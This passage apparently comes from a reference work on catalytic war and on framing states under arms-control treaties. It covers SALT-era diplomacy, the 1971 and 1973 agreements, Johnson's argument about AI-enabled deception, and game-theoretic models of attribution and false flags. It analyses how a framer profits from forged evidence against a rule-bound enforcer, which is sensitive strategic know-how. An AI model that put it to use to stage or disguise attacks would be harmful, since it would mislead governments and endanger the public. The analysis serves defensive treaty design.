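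The request may not have surprised the Americans. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the State Department's published SALT papers lists, under "provocative attacks", a memorandum by Smith about the first round in Helsinki. Smith wrote to President Nixon on 6 May that the delegation would present its views on accidents, unauthorised launches and provocative attack the following week. Washington made him revise the draft first. A 1973 government document published by the National Security Archive records that officials wanted to avoid suggesting that the two countries might set up joint systems to deal with accidental or unauthorised launches.

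The Americans seem to have assumed that the third party was China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on their common border in 1969. In June 1970 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent the president a record of a talk with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kissinger explained in his covering memorandum that the limited agreement the Soviets had in mind would restrict missile defences to protecting against attacks by third countries. Nixon underlined this and wrote "very significant! China" next to it, according to the source notes in *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. The index also connects China with provocative attack in three National Security Council memoranda.

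In July Semenov went further and handed Smith a note at a concert. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that month records Kissinger telling Dobrynin that the note seemed almost to propose an alliance of the two superpowers against countries that committed provocative acts. Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had had doubts about it himself, and that his government would drop the clause if it was an obstacle. But he also described an agreement on provocative attack as the major political fact for the Soviet Union.

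Kissinger expected little trouble over the technical means for each side to notify the other of an accident. He considered the cooperation that the Soviets were suggesting a separate question, because it would significantly change international relations as they had developed since the Second World War. He told Dobrynin that Nixon had read Semenov's note with great care and wanted to handle the political question at a higher level than SALT. Dobrynin avoided the offer and turned to the Middle East.

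The split was settled six months later, in January 1971. In another *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger recorded that he had told Dobrynin the United States did not want the arms talks to cover provocative attack, and that Dobrynin said he understood. An agreement on accidental war was simpler and could go ahead at the talks.

These exchanges are poor evidence that either government thought a catalytic attack likely. Moscow had reasons to want a common front against China whether or not it feared a disguised Chinese bomb. Kissinger's concern was the politics of the proposal, and he does not seem to have disputed the danger itself.

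The alliance would also have had a serious flaw as a protection against framing. Two powers that promise to act together against whoever commits a provocative act must first decide who committed it, which gives them an attribution problem of their own. The Soviet Union, as China's enemy, would have gained a motive to make an incident look Chinese. Nothing here suggests it planned to do this, but a treaty against framing can create a new opportunity for framing if it requires quick punishment of the suspected framer.

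### The agreements of 1971 and 1973

On 3 August 1971, Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff sent Kissinger a memorandum, *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), about new instructions that allowed Smith to initial a separate agreement on accidental war once Washington had approved the text. *Talking Points*, released by the CIA, shows that American officials also prepared to describe the agreement's main provisions to the Chinese prime minister, Zhou Enlai, before it was finished. Presumably they did not want Beijing to mistake it for the alliance that Semenov had suggested.

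The two governments signed the agreement on 30 September 1971, together with another that improved the hot line. Frank Barnaby, in a conference paper collected in *European Security, SALT, and U.S.-European Relations* (1972), regarded both as minor technical measures that built confidence but left the weapons untouched. They were modest as arms control, but they are more interesting as a way to counter deception by a third party.

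The 1971 agreement mentions other countries only in its preamble, which states that the agreement is not contrary to their interests. Several of its duties would nevertheless apply to a catalytic attack. Each government must immediately notify the other of an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation if it could create a risk of nuclear war. It must do the same if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act in a way that reduces the risk of the other misinterpreting its behaviour, and either may ask for information.

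None of these duties depends on knowing who was responsible. The signed text requires the two powers to talk when they cannot explain what has happened. That condition is much easier to meet in the first half hour than the one in Semenov's idea, which required them to identify a provocateur.

The 1971 agreement also offers only limited protection. It does not oblige the injured side to wait before retaliating, and a guilty government would deny an attack just as firmly as an innocent one. A message from Belmar would help only if Corvan could check part of it, or could see Belmar's forces doing what its leaders claimed. Still, the agreement at least gave the accused a recognised way to reach the accuser, whereas Finland in 1939 had evidence that nobody was obliged to listen to.

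The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed on 22 June 1973, deals with other countries more directly. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to act so as to exclude nuclear war between themselves and between either of them and any other country. Under Article IV, if relations between countries outside the agreement appear to risk a nuclear war involving either signatory, the two powers must begin urgent consultations and make every effort to avert it.

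In the agreement, the third country is a place where a crisis may start. The agreement has no provision for a state that stages an attack in another's name, and it creates no alliance against provocateurs. It also preserves the right of self-defence and each side's obligations to its allies, so a government that believed it was under attack would still have been legally free to respond.

### Catalytic war without a bomb

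Johnson's 2021 article revived the idea in a different form. He argues that a third party no longer needs its own nuclear weapon, because it can use cyberattacks, forged video or false reports to persuade a nuclear state that an attack is coming. The number of possible catalysts then grows from a few governments to any state or group with the necessary skills, and he expects AI to lower the skill required. Two of the old objections do not apply to this version, because the catalyst needs no arsenal and leaves no radioactive bomb debris. Johnson develops the argument at length in his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023).

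He adds what he calls a "double-sided catalytic attack", which convinces each of two states that the other has attacked it, making each both target and enforcer. In the one-sided case, Corvan might hesitate because Belmar seems surprised and its forces are not on alert. If both believe they are under attack, both put their forces on alert, and each alert seems to confirm the other side's fears.

The double deception is also more fragile in one respect, because it can fail if the victims talk to each other. If Corvan reports interference with its warning systems and Belmar replies that it has suffered the same, both have reason to suspect somebody else. The notification duty of 1971 would suit this situation unusually well if the two governments were still willing to talk.

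Johnson's evidence for this consists mainly of three scenarios that he labels as fictional. In one, a non-state group deceives two rivals at once. In another, false information about the movement of mobile missiles alarms a neighbour. In the third, a state circulates a forged video of another country's commanders planning a strike. Each time, the deceived government attacks because it expects to be attacked. In Kahn's version, by contrast, a bomb has already gone off. A government that has only seen alarming information has lost nothing yet and has more to gain from checking. Johnson's explanation for why it does not check is pressure from the military, fear of losing the first move and general confusion. But he assumes in the scenarios that it will not check, and sceptics found this step the hardest to believe.

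The real incidents he mentions support the claim that governments believe false warnings, but not the claim that they start nuclear wars because of them. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too, and the Israeli defence ministry then said the story was fiction. It is alarming that a senior minister answered an invented threat in public, but he only tweeted, and a denial was enough to correct the story. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack, and again no war followed.

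Johnson relies on psychology for that second claim. People under stress make fast, intuitive judgements, and operators may trust a machine's output too readily, which researchers call automation bias. This is plausible, and it would matter more if governments gave machines a larger role in nuclear decisions. Johnson also acknowledges that software might expose a forgery in time, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through a private channel. He suggests using social media as an independent check on official threat assessments, but this is hard to reconcile with one of his own scenarios, in which an attacker floods those platforms with false material.

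Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of Johnson's book, called it the most important work on preventing nuclear war in recent years and accepted its point about catalytic war, but added no real case. The book opens with another story, in which China and the United States fight a nuclear war in June 2025 that lasts less than two hours and that nobody can explain afterwards. Johnson did not offer the story as a forecast, so the fact that no such war happened proves little either way, but the case for catalytic war still rests on imagined events, as it did in 1960.

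Wildeford and Delaney argue that cyberattacks are easy to disguise and nuclear attacks are not. If they are right, Johnson may be correct that deception has become easier, and the sceptics may still be correct that nobody could easily fake a superpower's nuclear strike. An enforcer that acts on digital records would have to guard against digital deception.

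## Calculating what a framer stands to gain

A designer can estimate what an attempt to frame Belmar is worth to Ardia and see which features of the enforcer raise or lower that value. The formula below is this reference's own simplification, and all its numbers are invented. They illustrate the direction and size of each design choice's effect, but not how likely framing is in practice.

Let B be what Ardia gains if Belmar loses its chips for two years, with B set at 100 to fix the scale. Ardia gets this only if the planted records meet the trigger rule (probability a), the enforcer then acts (probability r), and nobody recognises the fake in time to stop the penalty. If d is the chance that somebody does, Ardia's expected gain is a·r·(1 − d)·B.

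Ardia must subtract the cost of staging, c, which it pays even if the plan fails. It also risks exposure. If e is the chance that investigators ever identify Ardia as the framer and L is what Ardia loses when they do, the expected loss is e·L. The value of the attempt is therefore

V = a·r·(1 − d)·B − c − e·L

Suppose the records have an even chance of meeting the rule (a = 0.5) and the penalty begins before anyone can check them (d = 0). Ardia loses 5 by staging the incident and has a 30% chance of losing another 40, so its expected loss is 5 + 12 = 17 before any gain. If the enforcer acts one time in five (r = 0.2), Ardia expects to gain 10, so V is −7. If the enforcer almost always acts (r = 0.95), the expected gain rises to 47.5 and V to +30.5. Framing breaks even at r = 0.34.

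The most similar published formula comes from the economics of police corruption. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, consider an officer who earns a reward for reporting offenders and could also earn it by reporting an innocent person. The state discovers the framing with probability q, in which case the officer pays a fine instead of keeping the reward. Framing is profitable on average when (1 − q) times the reward exceeds q times the fine. With a reward of 100 and a fine of 40, it is profitable if the chance of discovery is below about 71%. They conclude that rewards meant to stop officers taking bribes also encourage framing. A chip ban on Belmar is a similar reward, because Ardia can obtain it by supplying the right evidence.

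In their model, discovery both cancels the reward and triggers the fine. Under a treaty, inspectors might recognise the fake without learning who planted it, or might identify Ardia only after it has taken the lead in AI, so the formula needs separate terms for d and e. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) models accusations and, in an extension, includes the possibility that a false accuser is exposed and punished afterwards, much like e and L here. The formula also treats every term as fixed, whereas *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how attackers and a defender respond to each other when the defender cannot be sure who attacked.

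A framer acts on its own estimates, so it may go ahead even when V is negative. The Israeli planners of 1954 presumably expected their bombings in Egypt to succeed.

The value of 0.2 for a hesitant enforcer may also be too low. Alliances offer a rough comparison, since an ally promises in advance to do something that may hurt it. Leeds and colleagues reported in 2000 that states honoured their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time, but *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found 50%. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two centuries. With the other terms unchanged, V is 8 at r = 0.5 and 20.5 at r = 0.75, so a framer could gain even without automation.

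FFI's *Measuring alliance reliability* points out that these estimates count only alliances tested by a war between states and leave out those that prevented one. If attackers prefer victims with unreliable allies, alliances in general are more reliable than the figures suggest. But governments may have a stronger reason to defend an ally under attack than to punish a state over a computing cap, which would make r lower for a treaty.

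### Certainty, publicity and speed

An automated enforcer is usually certain to act, follows a published rule and acts quickly. A designer can choose each feature separately, and each affects a different term. Certainty raises r. A published rule raises a, because Ardia can keep preparing until its evidence is likely to pass. Speed lowers d, because it leaves less time to recognise a fake.

Suppose publication lets Ardia prepare until a reaches 0.8. The table compares this case with the baseline, first when nobody can check the evidence in time and then when checks catch 60% of fakes before the penalty begins.

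| How often the enforcer acts | Trigger rule | V with no time to check (d = 0) | V with time to check (d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time in five (r = 0.2) | Unpublished (a = 0.5) | −7 | −13 |
| One time in five (r = 0.2) | Published (a = 0.8) | −1 | −10.6 |
| Almost always (r = 0.95) | Unpublished (a = 0.5) | +30.5 | +2 |
| Almost always (r = 0.95) | Published (a = 0.8) | +59 | +13.4 |

Because the probabilities multiply, the features have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. When the enforcer is hesitant, the rule is unpublished and there is no time to check, publishing the rule alone adds 6 to V and making enforcement certain alone adds 37.5, but doing both adds 66. A designer who judged each change separately would therefore underestimate the danger. With a certain enforcer and a published rule, checks would have to catch about 78% of fakes before framing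 was no longer worthwhile.

Lowering r also weakens the treaty's deterrent, because an enforcer that acts only one time in five lets most real violators go unpunished. Raising d largely avoids this problem. A check that recognises fakes blocks only the penalties based on them, although a guilty state might use the checking period to stall or hide evidence. It is therefore usually better to take time to check than to leave the enforcer's response in doubt.

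A separate argument for keeping the response uncertain comes from *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), which finds that if an authority reacts too readily to informants' reports, the people reported can intimidate the informants into silence. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers inside data centres might therefore work better with r below 1, but this result does not cover forged records.

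A published rule also helps Belmar, because its officials know which records they would need to clear themselves. In the example, publication would leave V unchanged if this knowledge raised d from 0 to 0.375. It can do so only if the enforcer gives Belmar time to present those records.

AI may also make incidents easier to stage. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), AI agents imitated five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea on simulated networks. The agents broke into a business network in all ten runs, and 55–80% of the techniques they used there matched the public profile of the group they were imitating. In ten runs on a military network, AI defenders kept them out or held them to a stalemate. Seven of the eleven researchers work for a security company that develops such agents. Matching a public profile is easier than deceiving an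 investigator who also has private evidence.

If such tools cut c from 5 to 1, V would rise by only 4. The reduction matters more for framers who would otherwise lack the resources for an attempt. The same tools could also make Ardia harder to identify, and lowering e from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise V by another 8.

### Where the gain comes from

B can come from a weakened competitor, a broken alliance or a halted project.

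Blockchain designers have studied the first of these, because their systems also impose penalties by rule. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, validators put down deposits and earn rewards for signing messages that the network includes in its record. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes an attacker who controls slightly more than half of the validators and stops including everyone else's messages. The honest validators then earn nothing, so they leave. If the network divides a fixed total reward among those who remain, the attacker's income almost doubles. If it pays each validator a fixed rate, the attacker gains no extra income from driving the others out.

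This suggests that a rival's punishment is worth more to Ardia when the two compete for something in limited supply. If chip makers can sell Ardia the chips they withhold from Belmar, B includes both those chips and Belmar's delay.

Breaking a rival's alliance can be valuable enough to be a framer's whole aim. The Israeli planners of 1954 wanted to stop Western governments from helping Egypt. Under a treaty, a finding that Belmar had cheated might oblige Corvan to suspend its promise to defend Belmar. Ardia would then benefit until Corvan and Belmar reconciled, which could take longer than lifting a chip ban.

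The gain from halting a rival's project depends on who is next in the race. If Ardia frames Belmar and Corvan is between them in the race, Corvan gets most of the benefit while Ardia does the work and takes the risk. Ardia and Corvan might then each prefer to let the other attempt the framing.

B is hard to estimate because it depends on what Ardia wants. Buterin uses the griefing factor, which requires less guessing about motives. It is the harm an attacker can do to others for each dollar it gives up, and it is infinite if the harm costs the attacker nothing or earns it a profit. *Griefing* is video-game slang for playing to spoil the game for others, as *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* explains.

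A designer could use a rougher version that leaves out B and compares Belmar's expected loss with Ardia's expected cost. Suppose Belmar would lose 200 from the ban. In the baseline, its expected loss is 20 with the hesitant enforcer and 95 with the near-certain one, while Ardia's expected cost is 17 in both cases. For each unit Ardia spends or risks, Belmar therefore loses about 1.2 units with the hesitant enforcer and 5.6 with the near-certain one, whatever Ardia's motive.

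### When the violation is real

If Ardia provokes Belmar with threats instead of forging records, a is the chance that Belmar responds by exceeding the cap, multiplied by the chance that the monitoring system detects it. Better monitoring therefore raises Ardia's chance of success.

The other terms change too. There is no fake to recognise, so d is zero unless the rule gives Belmar a chance to explain why it broke the cap. Credible threats may cost more than forged records. Belmar knows who threatened it and will presumably say so, which makes e high. However, L may be small if the treaty does not forbid threats.

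Suppose Belmar gives in 40% of the time and the system catches 90% of real violations, so a = 0.36. With r = 0.95, B = 100, c = 15, e = 0.9 and L = 10, Ardia expects to gain 34.2 and lose 24, so V is 10.2. Ardia would rather forge, because it expects 30.5 from forgery against the same enforcer.

Suppose the treaty's members pay for much better sensors, which catch every real violation and accept Ardia's forgeries only 15% of the time. The value of forgery falls to −2.75, but the value of provocation rises to 14, so Ardia stops forging records and starts threatening Belmar. The sensors would not solve Belmar's problem, though they may still be worth buying because they also catch states that cheat without being provoked.

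To make provocation unprofitable, the treaty has to punish Ardia for it or let Belmar cite it as a defence. If penalties for coercive threats raised L from 10 to 40, V would fall to −16.8 even with the original sensors. If Belmar could instead show evidence of the threat before losing its chips, the enforcer could withhold the penalty in some cases, which would have the same effect as raising d.

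Provocation also has a natural limit, because a provoked Belmar really does have the extra computing. Until the penalty takes effect, Belmar may be more dangerous to Ardia than before, which reduces B. Faster enforcement shortens this period, so it makes provocation more attractive too.

### The case for an impartial enforcer

The comparison so far assumes people would be slow to punish Belmar. A supporter of automation could object that people hesitate to punish their friends but not states they dislike, citing Hungary's army leaders in 1941. Suppose most members of a council distrust Belmar, so forged records have an 80% chance of convincing them and they act on that belief 90% of the time. If nobody checks the records in time, V is 55, well above its value of 30.5 against a near-certain machine that applies the same test to every state.

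Framers can exploit existing suspicions. American authorities believe that Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony of the PyeongChang Winter Olympics with a cyberattack and made the attack appear to come from North Korea. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* argues that North Korea was an attractive choice because earlier attacks had already made people suspect it. An impartial rule would ignore that reputation, and so would lower a for a distrusted target. It would also remove the hostile official who doesn't want to hear that the evidence is false, so d might rise if the system allows time for checks.

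This argument is strong when the judges are hostile, but when they are friendly or indifferent, automation raises r and removes some of the accused state's protection. If the rule or the sensor coverage is slanted against Belmar, automation only moves the prejudice from the council into the design.

Supporters can also point out that the treaty binds Ardia too. If planting evidence counts as a violation, Ardia could lose its own chips as well as its neighbours' trust. If this raised L from 40 to 120, V against the near-certain enforcer would fall from 30.5 to 6.5. If the treaty's inspectors also raised the chance of identifying Ardia from 30% to 50%, V would fall to −17.5. A state outside the treaty would not face this penalty.

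But L depends on timing. If inspectors expose Ardia after it has spent a year building a lead, a chip ban may hurt it much less than at the start. The evidence against Ardia must also be strong enough to justify a penalty, and evidence of who planted a record may be much weaker than evidence that the record is false. Without a serious chance of punishment, L is still 40, regardless of the penalty in the treaty.

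### Framers with little to lose

A jailed militant may have tried something similar in 2008. On 28 November, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert for 24 hours, according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh and that he had wanted to raise tension between the two countries. Sheikh had little to lose, because he was facing the death penalty for his part in the murder of the journalist Daniel Pearl.

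The identification of Sheikh rests on unnamed investigators. Pakistan's military spokesman told Dawn that he thought the story could not be true, and Newsline's *Omar Saeed Sheikh* says its writer was at first inclined to dismiss it as a fantasy. The call and the alert have better support, since a diplomat who knew about the exchanges confirmed the first reports to Reuters.

Human checks limited the damage. The same caller tried to reach the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, but American officials did not put him through. According to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, Rice later phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had called Zardari, and he told her that he hadn't.

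Dawn's investigators said they had worked out within hours what happened. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008), published ten days after the call, quoted Pakistan's information minister as saying the call came from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry. If both accounts are accurate, part of the Pakistani government had recognised the hoax while another part was still defending the call as real. In the formula, a fake counts as recognised only once whoever controls the punishment accepts that it is fake.

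Someone in Sheikh's position can break even with a much lower chance of success. In the baseline, Ardia needs at least a 17% chance of getting Belmar punished, because the attempt costs it 17 on average and the prize is worth 100. If staging costs 1 and L is zero, a framer who values the prize equally needs only a 1% chance. Even a poor fake with a = 0.1 would then be worth trying, since V is +1 against the hesitant enforcer and +8.5 against the near-certain one. The framer can also keep trying, since it loses only 1 with each failure.

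Harsher penalties cannot deter a framer with nothing left to lose. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the fine for framing should be as high as the framer can pay, but this framer cannot pay any fine. The enforcer therefore has to rely on evidence that is hard to fake and on checks made before it acts.

Such framers usually have fewer resources than states, which should lower a. Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks a cyberattack on nuclear warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups for now. Faking consistent records from data centres, chip makers and power companies would also take much more than a telephone call. A state such as Ardia could supply the missing skills and let the group take the blame. If the group did not reveal who had helped it, and this arrangement lowered Ardia's chance of exposure from 30% to 10%, V would rise from 30.5 to 38.5.

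## Predicting who will be framed, and what that does to deterrence

A human enforcer weighing evidence also considers who was likely to have committed the act, and potential attackers plan around those suspicions. Baliga and colleagues modelled this with cyberattacks in mind, using several possible attackers and one defender, which is both the victim and the enforcer. The model predicts which party the others will imitate and shows how better evidence can lead to more attacks.

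### How the model works

In the first stage of the game, chance may give one attacker an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal representing everything it knows about a possible attack, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The defender decides whether to retaliate and against whom. One possible signal means business as usual, and the defender never retaliates after receiving it.

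The signal can lead the defender to raise a false alarm, miss a real attack (a detection failure) or blame the wrong attacker (a misidentification). The US Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm in 2018 when it told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which was a simulation by hackers working for the party in Michigan. Iran failed to detect the Stuxnet worm while it was damaging the country's centrifuges, and blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. In 1998, American investigators wrongly blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from.

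In the model, an attacker loses 1 if it is punished and gains x, on the same scale, from attacking. The defender gains y from punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one, so it punishes a suspect when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure.

An attacker compares its chance of punishment if it attacks with its chance if it does not, which may be above zero because of false alarms. It attacks when

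x > Σ (p(s) − q(s))·r(s)

For each signal s, p(s) is the probability that the defender sees s if this party attacks, q(s) is the probability that the defender sees s if nobody attacks, and r(s) is the probability that the defender then punishes this party. The sum is how much attacking raises the party's chance of punishment. If attacking raises that chance from 10% to 70%, the rise is 0.6, which deters an attack worth 0.5. If the party would face a 30% chance even when innocent, attacking raises it to 70% by only 0.4, which does not deter the same attack.

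### Hiding behind an aggressive neighbour

Suppose Ardia and Belmar are the only suspects in a series of hacks on Corvan, and a certain kind of code is four times as likely to appear in an Ardian attack as in a Belmari one. If the two attack equally often, finding this code makes Corvan 80% sure that Ardia is responsible. Corvan punishes a suspect when it is at least 75% sure, so it punishes Ardia. If Belmar then doubles its attacks, the probability that Ardia is responsible falls to 67%. Corvan no longer punishes Ardia on this evidence, which gives Ardia a reason to attack more.

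Baliga and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others never attack less often and usually attack more. They criticise the US Department of Defense for concentrating on China and Russia in its 2018 cyber strategy, because neglecting the other attackers would encourage them to attack, which would make China and Russia less suspect. The defender also cannot ignore an attacker that seems naturally peaceful, because if it blamed every hack on the more aggressive party, the peaceful one could attack without risk.

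This encouragement has a limit, because suspicion depends on how often each attacker acts relative to the others. If Ardia also doubles its attacks, Corvan is again 80% sure. This is why the model has only one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Models of crime waves often have several, since criminals who all offend at once can overwhelm the police.

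The mechanism depends on the defender's beliefs, and an automated enforcer with a fixed trigger rule has none. Each r(s) stays the same however often Belmar attacks, so Ardia cannot use Belmar's reputation to avoid blame. This is an advantage of automation, although Baliga and colleagues do not discuss automated treaties. The advantage shrinks if officials regularly adjust the rule based on who they think has been cheating.

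### Which parties a mimic chooses

Baliga and colleagues model false-flag operations by letting one attacker imitate the others. They allow only one mimic because several would each want to imitate whichever party the others were imitating, which would give the model many equilibria. They find that, other things being equal, the mimic more often imitates a party that is more aggressive, or easier to detect, identify or imitate.

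A mimic prefers to frame a party that is aggressive or easy to copy. Russian hackers who posed as North Koreans or used Iranian tools chose countries with a reputation for hacking. Less obviously, a party offers better cover when investigators usually detect its attacks and identify it correctly, because a falsely attributed attack is then a smaller share of those that seem to be its work. Suppose Belmar and Corvan each carry out ten attacks, and investigators correctly trace nine to Belmar but only four to Corvan. If Ardia adds one attack with a false trail to Belmar, it is responsible for one in ten of the attacks that seem to come from Belmar. With a false trail to Corvan, it would be responsible for one in five of those that seem to come from Corvan.

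This is a problem for a treaty that rewards openness. A state that accepts many sensors and inspectors makes its own violations easy to identify, so records that point to it become more believable. However, the model leaves out the accused party's chance to answer, and an open Belmar could clear itself more easily if given time.

The result also ranks two parties only if one scores at least as high as the other on all four characteristics, so it does not predict whether a mimic would prefer an aggressive state with distinctive methods or a quiet one whose methods are easy to copy.

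Frequent imitation can also protect the party being imitated. A 2009 report on GhostNet, a worldwide computer infiltration traced to China, acknowledged that another state might have operated from there to mislead observers. The United States seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate for such attacks, and Baliga and colleagues think fear of false flags was a key reason. A defender that knows about mimicry discounts evidence against the usual suspect, which helps that suspect whether or not it is guilty. A defender bound by a fixed rule would not discount the evidence, so it would keep punishing the usual suspect for what others did.

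### When better information leads to more attacks

Their first numerical example has Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. In each round, Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody gets a chance to attack, with equal probability. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Its sensors miss a third of Israeli attacks. An upgrade lets them detect every one, but the attacks they used to miss look like Saudi ones.

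| What happened | No sign of attack | Sign pointing to Israel | Sign pointing to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia attacked | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israel attacked, before the upgrade | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel attacked, after the upgrade | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before the upgrade, Israel attacks at four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. A sign pointing to Israel is correct 76% of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and a sign pointing to Saudi Arabia is always correct. The threat of retaliation deters both countries from their less valuable attacks.

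After the upgrade, Iran detects every Israeli attack, but the sign it sees may point to Saudi Arabia. At the old attack rates, a sign pointing to Saudi Arabia would be correct only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. More of the signs pointing to Israel now come from Saudi attacks, so the probability that such a sign is correct falls from 76% to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

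The second example shows that information can backfire even when it only adds detail. A single attacker gains 1/3 from each attack, and the defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that an attack took place. A weak sign, such as traffic from North Korean servers, appears after 3/4 of attacks but also 1/4 of the time when nobody has attacked. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks at 1/4 of its opportunities and the defender retaliates after 2/3 of weak signs.

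Investigators then discover a piece of code that only the North Koreans use, and it appears in a quarter of all attacks. The defender is now certain to retaliate after those attacks. But finding the servers without the code is now weaker evidence of guilt, because a real attack might well have contained it. At the old attack rate, the probability of guilt after this weak sign alone falls from 50% to 40%, so the defender would stop retaliating after it. The attacker would then face only a 25% risk of punishment for a gain of 1/3, so it attacks more often. When its attack rate reaches 1/3, a weak sign again implies a 50% chance of guilt, and the defender is willing to retaliate after some weak signs.

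In the model, reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence, and neither does detecting more attacks without changing how well investigators identify the attacker. Detecting previously missed attacks also helps if the evidence then points only to the real attacker. An attack that investigators notice but cannot confidently attribute can do more harm than one they miss, because it casts doubt on the evidence against everyone else. All these results assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is.

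Both failures happen because a better-informed defender hesitates more, which a fixed rule would prevent. Suppose the defender in the second example had committed to keep retaliating after 2/3 of weak signs and after every strong one. Attacking would then raise the chance of punishment by about 0.42, more than the gain of 1/3, so the attacks would stop. But every weak sign would then be a false alarm, and the defender would still punish an innocent party after 2/3 of them.

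### What commitment adds

Baliga and colleagues also study a defender that can commit in advance to how it will respond to each signal. They prove that this commitment never makes any attacker attack more often and generally makes all of them attack less. A defender that commits in advance can take into account the attacks its threat will prevent, whereas one that decides after seeing the signal weighs only the benefit of punishing a likely culprit against the harm of punishing an innocent party.

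However, the best policy can involve punishing less after some signals. In another of their examples, one attacker has an opportunity half the time, and each attack is worth either 1/4 or 1 to it, with equal probability. The defender may see a strong sign, which is three times as likely after an attack as without one, or an ambiguous sign, which is equally likely either way. Without commitment, the defender punishes half the time after either sign. Attacking then raises the attacker's risk of punishment by only 1/6, so it attacks at every opportunity. The best commitment is to punish 3/4 of the time after the strong sign and never after the ambiguous one. Attacking then raises the risk by 1/4, which is just enough to prevent the less valuable attacks and halves the attack rate.

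Punishing after the ambiguous sign did not deter attacks, because attacking did not make that sign more likely. When nobody attacks, no longer punishing after that sign lowers the chance of wrongful punishment from 1/4 to 1/8, even though the defender has become harsher after strong evidence. A designer therefore needs to know how much more often each kind of evidence appears when a state cheats than when it complies. Evidence that appears equally often in both cases should not trigger a penalty.

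In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recommend that the United States adopt the same combination of harsher retaliation when attribution is clear and restraint when it is ambiguous. They also advise focusing on the adversaries easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. A slightly higher risk of punishment may stop a state that is nearly indifferent about attacking, but not one that will attack whatever happens. They doubt the proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, since a server's location is weak evidence of who is responsible.

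In the model, adding a weapon that hurts attackers more than the existing one always improves deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure of the culprit may use the milder weapon instead of the stronger one. A treaty council that could issue warnings instead of chip bans might have the same problem. A rule that fixes in advance which evidence leads to a warning would remove the temptation to issue one in place of a ban.

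However, a commitment has to be credible. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) study a defender that can claim to have the power to retaliate but cannot prove it, because demonstrating a cyber weapon would reveal the flaw it exploits and make it useless. The 2019 draft, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), shows that the defender cannot always tell the truth in equilibrium, because if attackers believed it, it would sometimes gain by lying. Partly truthful statements can still deter attacks in some cases. In others, the defender does better by attracting more attacks, partly because it then punishes the innocent less often and is better prepared when the attacks come.

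A treaty can avoid much of this problem by publishing a rule that members can inspect and test, so that they do not have to take the enforcer's word for how it will respond. The problem remains for anything the treaty body keeps secret, such as its ability to recognise forgeries. If the body exaggerated that ability, Ardia would have good reason to doubt the claim.

An enforcer that must act also loses the option of tolerating an attack. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models the technical and strategic sides of attribution and identifies conditions under which a victim does better to tolerate an attack than to blame someone publicly. Co-author Robert Axelrod told R&D World that always blaming and retaliating is a mistake because the attacker may not be vulnerable. Alexander Furnas said in the University of Michigan's *When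 Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* that the harm done by mistaken blame can also weaken deterrence. A trigger rule allows tolerance only if its designers write in the exceptions beforehand.

### Adding the framer's motive

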